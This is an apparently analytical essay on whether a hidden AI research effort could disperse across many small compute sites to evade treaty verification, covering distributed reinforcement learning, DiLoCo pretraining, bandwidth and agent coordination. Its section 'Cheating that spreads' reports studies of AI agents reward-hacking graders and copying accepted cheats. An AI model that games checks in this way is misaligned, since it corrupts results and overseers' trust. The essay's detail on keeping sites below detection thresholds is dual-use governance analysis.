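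Recent evidence from Anthropic has not settled how much each input matters. METR, an independent evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

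Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and some of the extra progress then comes from that computing. Allowing for this brings AI's share below half. METR's finding about training doesn't rule this out, since a company can use more computing for experiments without making its final training runs larger.

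The two explanations have different consequences for a treaty. If AI labour was the main cause, a hidden effort could make a lot of progress with agents and few experiments. If the main cause was computing for experiments, the number of chips a hidden effort had would limit its progress, and Tadepalli concludes that the result favours rules restricting R&D computing. Such rules would probably slow research rather than stop it. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that holding research on AI capabilities to 15% of companies' computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

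### Better methods and the computing behind them

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, but that computing remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

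The statement about algorithms supports the case for dispersal, and so does OpenAI's record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that since early 2026 the company's base models have been getting better at predicting text about seven times faster than between 2022 and 2025. If progress comes mainly from better methods, a violator can advance without a frontier-sized training run. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress may speed up even if training runs don't grow much, as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

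Better methods also shrink the runs that a violator eventually needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4.6 × 10²³ in three years, which a site with 100 H100s could perform in six months. But if part of the sixfold gain appears only in frontier-sized runs, a small site would benefit less and have to wait longer.

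The day after Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026) wrote in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure of 10²⁶ was really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing. The worry is reasonable, but the figure needs qualifying. A reply pointed out that it covers most of the year's Claude models, and that the most capable ones may have used more. Even 10²⁵ operations would take a site with 100 H100s more than ten years, so models in this range are out of reach for a single small site today. The same 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 H100s working together 39 days.

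Kaplan's other statement, about the importance of computing, is less encouraging for a violator. Anthropic found its better methods with an R&D budget that could have rented more than 200,000 H100s in 2025, so its success doesn't show that an effort with 10,000 could have found them. Lagging companies can copy what the leaders discover, as MiniMax and Z.ai may have done. If an agreement restricted this research everywhere, a violator would have fewer new discoveries to copy and would have to run more failed experiments of its own.

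But a violator may not need to run the large tests straight away. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training runs without slowing software research leads to a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that can cause a sudden burst of progress once large runs resume. Lifland has AI companies in mind, but hidden sites could build up a similar stock by running thousands of small experiments and keeping the methods whose gains grow with scale. A state that later left the agreement could test the best of these methods on its declared data centres within days or weeks. Some would fail, and inspectors could not easily predict how many would work.

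## How would results from many sites be gathered to train a better model?

Almost everything that research agents produce is text, so a central site can collect it over an ordinary connection. Retraining the agents' model is harder because the improved weights have to go back to every site. Sending a trillion weights to a site takes nearly a day on a 100-megabit line, though compression may cut this to under half an hour. A violator can also pretrain a new model across many small sites, but the more sites it uses, the more computing it wastes.

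### Code, findings and rollouts

An effort can benefit from its agents' code and findings without retraining its model. Suppose an agent at one site finds a way to process 20% more tokens on each chip. The change is a few kilobytes of code, and once the other sites install it, they can run about 20% more agents on the same chips. Findings are just as easy to share. If an agent learns that a training method stops helping above a certain size, it can write a short report for agents at other sites to read before they plan their own experiments.

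The agents would get better at research only through better notes and tools. Notes can stop an agent from repeating a failed experiment, but they take up room in its conversation and probably do little to improve its research taste. To improve that, the developer has to change the model's weights by training on rollouts.

A rollout, or scored attempt at a task, takes up about half a megabyte of text if it is 120,000 tokens long. If a hundred sites together produce 10,000 such rollouts, each site sends about 50 megabytes, which takes four seconds at 100 megabits a second. The central site can receive all of them in under seven minutes at the same speed.

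The simplest way to use rollouts is to keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Ten billion tokens of successful rollouts take up about 40 gigabytes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on them takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations (six per weight per token), or a little over two days on 100 H100s. The new weights have to be sent to the sites only once, so a violator could repeat this every few months with very little traffic. But the model learns nothing from its failures, and it learns from old successes rather than from what it can do after each improvement.

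### How reinforcement learning works across sites

Reinforcement learning deals with both problems, but it needs new weights again and again. Across many sites, one round goes like this:

1. The central site sends the current weights to the other sites.
2. Each site gives its model copies a set of tasks, with several attempts at each task.
3. A program at the site scores the attempts, for example by running tests on the code that the model wrote.
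4. The sites send the scored rollouts to the central site.
5. The central site computes how to change the weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
6. The central site sends out the new weights, and the next round begins.

The central site needs a way to decide what counts as better. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe the most common method for training models to reason, which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

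advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task. Four succeed and score 1, and twelve fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts and less likely to produce that of the failed ones, in proportion to the advantages. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the central site gets no training signal from the group.

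Only the fifth step is training. The second step is inference, which the sites do, and they can usually score attempts on ordinary processors. Scoring may take much more computation for AI research than for mathematics or short programs, because a site may have to rerun an agent's experiment to check the result. That would use more of the site's chips but add hardly any traffic, since the site only has to report a score.

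### Sending the new weights back

The last step involves far more data than the others. Sending a terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours.

| What each site receives | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 32 billion weights at 16 bits | 62 GB | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
| A model with 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
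| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |

Miahi and Belilovsky's test runs lasted 400 steps. If the sites had to receive a new terabyte of data before each of 400 rounds, the transfers alone would take about a year at 100 megabits a second, or 37 days at 1 gigabit.

These times also depend on the central site being able to send to all the others at once. Sending a terabyte separately to a hundred sites would take more than nine days over a single 1-gigabit connection. The central site would need a much faster connection than the others, or intermediate servers to pass the weights on.

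Sites can avoid most of the waiting by working with old weights while the new ones arrive, which is called asynchronous reinforcement learning. The central site then trains on rollouts from a slightly outdated model. On a 100-megabit line, a new terabyte version takes 22 hours to arrive, and the site uses it for another 22 hours until the next one arrives, so the weights are 44 hours old when they are replaced. If training can tolerate weights up to four rounds old, rounds can be as short as 11 hours, and 400 of them take about six months instead of a year. The sites also keep their chips busy the whole time.

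Compression helps much more. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of a model's weights, in the form the sites use, don't change from one step to the next. Models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which are fairly coarse. Around a weight of 0.01, the format can't represent a change much smaller than 0.00004, and a typical step of reinforcement learning changes a weight by only about 0.000003. The central site keeps a more precise copy in which these small changes add up, and it only has to send a weight to the other sites when its rounded value changes.

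For a model with 7 billion weights, this reduced each update from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiving sites ended up with exactly the same weights as if they had received the full set. With 50 seconds between updates, the connection speed needed to keep chips busy 90% of the time fell from about 20 gigabits a second to 0.2. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a similar lossless method with about a hundredfold reduction.

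If a trillion-weight model behaves the same way, an update would be perhaps 10 to 20 gigabytes, which would take 13 to 27 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect only in models with up to 7 billion weights. It also depends on small training steps, so a developer who took larger ones would have more changes to send. But larger steps made training unstable in their tests, which gives developers a separate reason to avoid them. More than 98.5% of the weights stayed the same at each step even when the model learned from delayed rollouts, up to 31 steps old.

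Research agents also work on one task for hours, so rounds would be long anyway. If a typical attempt takes five hours, a 20-minute delivery adds little time.

### INTELLECT-2 and what came after it

The US company Prime Intellect tried this kind of training over the internet in 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Volunteers around the world generated rollouts on their own chips, while Prime Intellect computed the updates on one central cluster. The tasks were 285,000 mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check. Each round used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems.

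Sending the 62 gigabytes of weights to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second. In the main run, the central cluster had enough checked rollouts for the next round about 29 minutes after the weights arrived, and it needed about 21 minutes for its own part of a round. The stages overlapped, so the central chips were rarely idle. The volunteers generated rollouts with weights that were at least two rounds old. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues had tested longer delays on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which learned just as well with delays of up to four rounds.

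The INTELLECT-2 run improved the model only slightly. Its score on a set of 2024 competition mathematics problems rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and on a programming test from 66.1 to 67.8, but it got a little worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. The run is therefore good evidence that the loop works across distant sites, but much weaker evidence about how much it can improve a model.

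Prime Intellect couldn't trust its volunteers, so it had to check that they had used the right model and hadn't cut their answers short. A state that controlled all the sites could skip most of these checks. But it would have to transfer 25 times as many gigabytes to send a model of K3's size, and research tasks are much harder to score than competition problems.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Prime Intellect went back to a single location for its next and larger run, INTELLECT-3, which used up to 512 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A company that specialises in decentralised training would presumably have dispersed this run too if that were just as convenient, although one decision by one company is weak evidence. Epoch AI is more optimistic and thinks INTELLECT-3 prepares the way for larger dispersed runs.

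### How small can the training share be?

In INTELLECT-2, generating rollouts took 4 to 4.5 times as many operations as computing the updates. At the higher ratio, the central cluster, which computed the updates, performed 18% of the operations. Its share of the chips could be even smaller, because a chip performs fewer operations per hour when generating text than when training.

Suppose a violator goes further and uses 95% of its chips for rollouts and 5% for training. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, the 5% could handle the rollouts from only about 22.5% of the chips, so the violator would have to discard roughly three out of four rollouts. That may do little harm if it keeps the most informative ones. Prime Intellect already discarded groups in which every attempt got the same score, and published tests suggest that the results of reinforcement learning start to get worse only when the trainer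 keeps around a sixteenth of the rollouts. Harder tasks also increase the share of computing needed for inference, since a model needs more attempts to produce a few successes.

This is a serious problem for agreements that allow inference but restrict training. In an effort with 10,000 H100-equivalents, 9,500 could run only inference while the other 500 did all the training. A rule that stopped training on the 9,500 would have hardly any effect. Enforcers would have to find the 500, or stop rollouts and weights from moving between the two groups.

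But the training share can't shrink indefinitely, because training needs more memory than inference. Besides the weights, the central site has to store the changes it is computing and a record of earlier ones, commonly about 16 bytes per weight in all. A trillion-weight model therefore needs 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, not counting room for the rollouts. K3 would need about 45 terabytes, or 560 H100s. Developers can lower these numbers by sacrificing some speed or precision. Even so, a central site for a model of K3's size would probably need several hundred chips, although 32 H100s are enough to run it.

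### Pretraining across many sites

Pretraining is harder to disperse than reinforcement learning because it doesn't include a large share of independent inference. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the large data centres developers have used for pretraining are useful to governments because they are easy to detect and belong to only a few organisations.

The best-known way to spread pretraining across sites is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site has its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. All the sites start with the same weights and then train alone for a fixed number of steps, after which each one compares its new weights with the old ones. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model:

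new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

Here α controls how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. In practice, DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging.

According to Epoch AI, sites can train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, this would cut the time a site spends sending updates from about 50 years to 37 days.

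The main disadvantage is that the sites' models diverge while they train separately. Two sites may find different improvements that work well on their own but not when averaged. Using data from DiLoCo experiments, Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need 1.5 times as much computing as one site to reach the same quality. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the computing needed by another 1.5, a hundred sites need about 2.5 times as much as one site, and 10,000 sites need about six times as much.

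The loss in quality seems to shrink as models get larger. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fits formulas to DiLoCo runs of different sizes to predict how well larger models will do. In many settings, the formulas predicted that DiLoCo would produce a better model than ordinary training on the same data. Larger test runs confirmed this while exchanging less than a hundredth as much data as ordinary training does. These results are encouraging for a dispersed effort, but there is still a penalty for using many sites.

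*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a training method that no longer requires sites to work in step. The method divides the chips into groups that train at their own pace and send their weights, one part at a time, to a central program. That program combines whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or failed groups. With eight groups, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights did about as well on tests as models trained the ordinary way. The groups could also use different generations of chips, which would help a violator that has to use whatever chips it can get.

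The central program only stores and averages weights, so it runs on ordinary processors. An inspector looking for a central site with many AI chips might therefore find none.

Google has also used the method on a real network. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second. But the sites were a few large data centres belonging to one company, and even 0.84 gigabits a second is about eight times the capacity of the 100-megabit line in the earlier examples.

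### The largest public run

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run closer to what a hidden effort might look like. Volunteers contributed chips over the internet to train a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At most 20 participants contributed to any one round, and the average was about 17. Each had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, which would put them just above the declaration threshold in the MIRI draft.

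Participants trained alone for 30 steps at a time and then exchanged compressed updates. In each block of 4,096 weights, they sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. That is 896 bits per block. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per weight would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Participants saved what they left out and added it to the next round, so small changes were eventually sent.

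The resulting model is about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. It scored higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1 against 65.6) but lower on a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). Meta used nearly twice as much training data, so spreading the training across sites evidently did not greatly harm the model, though the two developers also used different data and methods.

Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues conclude that the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, over connections of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads.

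The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with those speeds. Under the compression scheme just described, one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes, which takes nearly two and a half minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second. Downloading updates from 19 others at 500 megabits a second takes another ten minutes. The actual connections were probably faster, since at the stated speeds the chips would have been idle about a third of the time. At either speed, each participant sent and received about 40 gigabytes in total per round. A site that runs a thousand research agents and sends out only their code and findings, at 100 megabytes a day in total, would take more than a year to send that much.

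At the average number of participants, the run needed about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days. It used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is about half the maximum the MIRI draft would allow and about 1/200 of a frontier run of 10²⁶. The same participants would need more than four and a half years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that dispersed training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but in December 2025 the largest were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs. It expects frontier-scale training over the internet to be technically feasible, but doubts that decentralised developers will collect enough chips for it this decade. That forecast is about volunteers and small companies. It is a poor guide to what a state could do, because a state has more money and can divert chips from other uses.

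### What would a larger run cost?

The most detailed estimate for a violator comes from Robi Rahman of MIRI, who simulated how large a model a developer could pretrain in two years if every site stayed below the draft's declaration threshold and had only a 100-megabit connection (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Rahman focuses on pretraining as the hardest case, since reinforcement learning is easier to disperse.

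The simulation multiplies the total number of operations by an efficiency factor, which combines the losses from infrequent exchanges, compressed updates and drift between sites. Infrequent exchanges waste about 2% to 10% of the computing, and compression about 1%. Drift is usually by far the largest loss and can waste 10% to 85%. Overall efficiency falls from about 80% with two sites to 37% with a few dozen and 15% with several hundred.

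Rahman also adjusts for the size of the model. Each site has to hold a complete copy for training, so small sites can only train fairly small models. A violator with a lot of computing then has to train a small model on far more data than is efficient. To account for this, Rahman calculates how much computing a developer with a single large cluster would need to train an equally good model.

| Operations, after losses from dispersal | Cost of hardware | Operations a single cluster would need for the same quality |
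|---|---|---|
| About 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Small sites work well up to about 10²⁵ operations and poorly above that. The third row costs over 120 times as much as the second, but its quality-adjusted figure is only 3.3 times as high. At the highest level, Rahman's violator also has to split copies of the model across sites, which adds further losses. So a rule that keeps sites small would meaningfully limit frontier pretraining, even if it can't prevent runs well above the draft's limit of 10²⁴.

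The adjustment for size probably penalizes research agents too much. As Rahman notes, developers often train a small model for longer because it is cheaper to run. A dispersed effort has even more reason to do this, since a small model also fits at more sites.

Connection speed matters more for training than for running agents. A training run of 10²⁵ operations costs $13 million at 1 gigabit a second, $31 million at 100 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits.

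The larger figures should be treated with a lot of caution. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies training together. The simulation extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B is a useful check, but it had only about 17 participants at a time, and its reported exchange times seem too short for the speed of its connections. Rahman considers it a robust finding that dispersed training can exceed the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, but sees substantial uncertainty in the exact values above 10²⁶ operations.

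Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the violator. The violator has as much good training data as it needs, goes undetected for two years, and uses sites that always finish on time. The simulation also prices chips as if anyone could buy them, though chip accounting might prevent that.

In the earlier example, 10,000 H100-equivalents are split across a hundred sites. In one building, these chips would take 39 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. Getting the same result across a hundred sites would take about three months of training by Epoch AI's rule, or five months at Rahman's efficiency of 26% for a similar number of sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take between two and a half and four years. Memory would also limit the size of the model. A site with 100 H100s can train at most 500 billion weights at 16 bytes each, so it could run K3 but could not train a model of that size on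 its own.

### Does the effort still need a central site?

Reinforcement learning across many sites doesn't require a central training site, but having one has advantages. Miahi and Belilovsky also tried splitting the training itself among several trainers, which each ran eight steps independently and then exchanged compressed differences in their weights, as in DiLoCo. In tests on mathematics problems with four models, this worked as well as ordinary DiLoCo. But for the 7-billion-weight model, keeping the trainers busy took about 2.6 gigabits a second, 13 times as much as sending new weights to the sites that generate rollouts. With a single central site, a violator would avoid that traffic and need only one site with enough memory for training.

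For an effort with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the central site would probably have between 500 (the 5% share) and 1,800 (INTELLECT-2's ratio) of them. It would draw roughly 0.5 to 1.8 megawatts. The site would be far above the declaration threshold in the MIRI draft but well below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites can be expected to detect a site.

The training site would still be the best one for inspectors to look for. It would be 5 to 18 times as large as the others in the hundred-site example, and its staff would be more likely to know the purpose of the whole effort. Its network traffic would also be unusual. Sending 10 to 20 gigabytes of weights to each of a hundred sites every hour takes 2 to 4 gigabits a second, either from the site itself or from servers that pass the weights on. A violator could reduce this traffic by updating the model less often, but the model would then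 improve more slowly.

Finding the central training site would stop the model from improving, at least until the violator built another. The other sites would still have the latest weights, so they could continue the research, writing code and running experiments. If the violator only wanted code and findings, or pretrained its model with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, there might be no central training site to find.

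## What does it cost to coordinate research across many sites?

Coordinating research agents across many sites takes little more effort than coordinating them in one building, because they share mostly text. Agents that work together waste some effort, sometimes a lot, but they would waste most of it in a single building too. The extra cost of using many sites comes mainly from installing, repairing and guarding equipment at each site, and from giving each one a copy of the model or access to one.

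### What the agents have to share

A team of agents needs a shared code base, so that one agent's improvement reaches the others. It also needs records of who is working on what, the results so far, and what failed. Datasets and model weights are larger, but sites exchange them less often.

A large team of AI agents can coordinate with few shared resources. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic run in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access and reached the others only through a shared code repository and a database, where agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Anthropic had also tried teams of 100 on one shared machine, but had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because the machine ran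 out of memory, disk space or processing power.

The 1,000 agents wrote roughly 2 billion tokens. If every site received all of this text, each would need a connection of about 0.6 megabits a second. The finished proof had about 1.9 million lines, or about 90 megabytes at 50 bytes a line.

OpenAI used thousands of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, according to ClawBeat's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026). Even at 2,000 bytes per message, the traffic would average only 0.14 megabits a second.

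### How output grows with the number of agents

Without a shared list of tasks, agents repeat each other's work. If 1,000 agents each pick one of 1,000 equally promising ideas at random, they will try only about 632 different ones. Real agents would probably do worse, because copies of the same model tend to favour the same ideas. A list of claimed tasks prevents most of this duplication and takes up a few hundred kilobytes.

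Sharing results during the work can help much more than avoiding duplication. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with equal-sized teams that shared a log, mainly on 25 unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Teams of five solved 8.0% of the games, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. It would have taken 33 independent agents to match a team of five. Most of the gain came from a few games, since the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could solve hardly any of the others.

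Agents that communicated also did worse than independent agents at first, until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. At 30 tokens a second this takes under four hours, so agents that work for days would soon overcome this disadvantage.

Park and colleagues also cite earlier studies, several from 2025, with less encouraging results. Agents that only debated often did no better than agents working independently, and some groups abandoned a good answer for a worse one. Teams clearly helped when a task could be divided into cleanly separate parts.

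Agents sometimes make more progress when they share less. *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, 2026) studied teams of 32 coding agents. When every agent could see all the others' programs and scores, the agents copied the early leader and soon stopped improving. In sparse networks, where each agent saw only three or six others, they kept pursuing different approaches for longer. After the fully connected teams had stalled, the sparse ones gained 5 to 16 times more on a hidden test. Bakker ran each condition only three or four times, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

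These results are compatible. Park and colleagues tested teams of up to five and told each agent to try something different, while Bakker's sparsely connected agents each saw about as many colleagues as a member of such a team. A site with 100 H100s could run dozens of agents, enough for several teams of this size. The site could get much of the benefit of communication internally, while occasionally exchanging results with a few other sites. Cutting the links between sites would therefore hinder research less than one might hope.

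Agents have more trouble when their tasks depend on one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and answers, but struggle as long-lived peers with no hierarchy. In one of its experiments, 45 agents shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, according to a Chinese summary by 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but it also searched more code. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

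Looking for flaws is easy to divide up. 冷眸 notes that when tasks depended on each other, adding agents did not automatically help, and that some groups avoided conflict by dividing the work so completely that they stopped cooperating. Groups also struggled to reach the right conclusion when each member held only part of the information. This is a concern for dispersed research, where an experiment at one site may explain a failure at another.

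A violator could reduce these problems by putting one agent or person in charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested agents that each served a different user but shared something, such as a budget. The group did worse in all four test environments than when one agent served everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget. Hidden sites that all serve the same violator have less reason to compete, though they might still queue for the few places that can run large experiments.

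The waste is also shrinking as developers learn how to organise agents. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares older and newer agent teams at Cursor, a coding tools company, on building a database program from scratch. With better coordination, the newer teams achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many parallel agents will bring dramatic gains in capability. That may be right, but it applies equally to a million agents in one data centre, so it is a reason for inspectors to worry less about automated research in general rather than about small sites in particular.

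### Big teams and checkable work

The large mathematics projects of autumn 2026 are the best evidence that many agents can cooperate for days or weeks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checkable proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents took 11 days to write 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

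Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded on a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it and kept each statement in its own file. An agent could ask the platform which statements were ready to work on, and it didn't have to edit a file that was already in use.

The later run, with 1,000 agents, took about a ninth of the time without this platform or a researcher to direct it. Its agents also used a newer model and started with 47 results from the first project, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how speed grows with the number of agents. In September, fewer than a hundred agents together wrote about 6,300 tokens a second, an average of at least 63 each. Agents in the later run averaged about 19 tokens a second. Some of them may have spent a lot of time waiting for others' results or for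 the proof checker, although differences in the model and setup could also explain the drop.

In October, dozens of agents at the company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents wrote 43.1 million lines in the proof language Lean in 24 days, with 34 noteworthy departures from the published proofs.

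Axiom's agents had plenty of human help. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, most of them engineers. A hidden effort might need a similar group of experts, but they could work from one place.

Both projects had a great advantage over most research because the agents had exact statements to prove and Lean could check each piece within minutes. An agent could use another agent's theorem without trusting that agent or reading the proof. The result of an AI experiment is less certain. It may depend on a lucky random start, or hold for a small model but fail for a large one, and checking it can take as many chips as the original experiment.

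Park and colleagues found that communication helped when agents could measure their progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often can't tell from feedback during the work which attempt is better, teams of two did no better than two independent agents. They also point out that a real conceptual advance may change a measured score by less than the noise.

AI research falls somewhere in between. Agents can easily measure whether new code runs faster or a small model predicts text better, but they have more trouble telling which line of research deserves the next thousand experiments. I expect dispersed teams to be good at steady engineering with clear scores, and much less reliable at choosing a research direction.

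### Cheating that spreads

Automatic checking works only if agents can't fool the checker. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematical problems, and one of them found a flaw that made the grader accept false proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how the platform put every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents came across the false ones while looking for good techniques. The agents falsely "solved" the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes. According to tbreak, about a quarter of the agents objected or warned others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

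*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of contagion, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test.

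When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, how often they cheated depended on what they had seen their colleagues do. The figures below come from separate experiments with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
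| An accepted cheat | 94% |

Catching a cheat does not fully undo the damage once other agents have read the cheating work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

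How much this would affect a real research effort depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code base and ran Claude Code 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it either, so others could still build on a false result.

Vaid's rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because Vaid planted most of the first cheats and used tasks that agents could pass only by cheating. Evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread between agents, but notes that those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

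Running agents at separate sites would probably slow the spread of cheating. In Bakker's experiments, agents learned to exploit the local grader, and this spread in all four fully connected teams but in only one of 13 sparsely connected ones. Vaid found somewhat less cheating in networks made up of close-knit groups than in randomly connected ones (26% against 34%), though the experiment was too small to give the difference much weight. When a fresh agent took over with only another agent's notes, exposure to a cheat had little effect on how it handled a new problem.

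But separation can't prevent cheating from starting. If a site runs 70 agents on tasks like Vaid's, about five will cheat without any outside influence. Sites would also most want to exchange accepted results, and accepted cheats were the most contagious kind in the experiments. If sites exchange only scores and summaries, agents elsewhere can't see how a colleague got a result, so a false one could go unnoticed for longer. Honest agents would also have less chance to warn others, and in Vaid's networks such warnings held cheating at 12% instead of 30%.

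The obvious remedy is to have another site repeat important experiments before anyone relies on the results. If one experiment in ten produces a result worth checking, this adds about 10% to the computing used for experiments. A large data centre would need much the same checks, so dispersal accounts for only part of that increase. Rollouts also need checking, because a central site that trains on rollouts in which cheating succeeded may teach the next model to cheat. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting harm.

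### Equipment and idle chips

Sites can share text more easily than hardware. Rahman estimates the cost of a cluster by multiplying the price of its chips by 1.64 to cover the servers and by 1.23 to cover turning them into a cluster. At $25,000 per H100, a cluster of 10,000 chips costs about $500 million. Rahman uses the same factors for two sites and for thousands, so the estimate doesn't include any extra cost for duplicated equipment.

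If small sites doubled the cluster part of the bill, the total would rise by 19%, or about $94 million. That may be an overestimate, because research agents don't need the fast network that joins thousands of chips in a training cluster. But a hundred sites would also need a hundred installations, which would keep ten crews busy for about five months if each installation took one crew two weeks.

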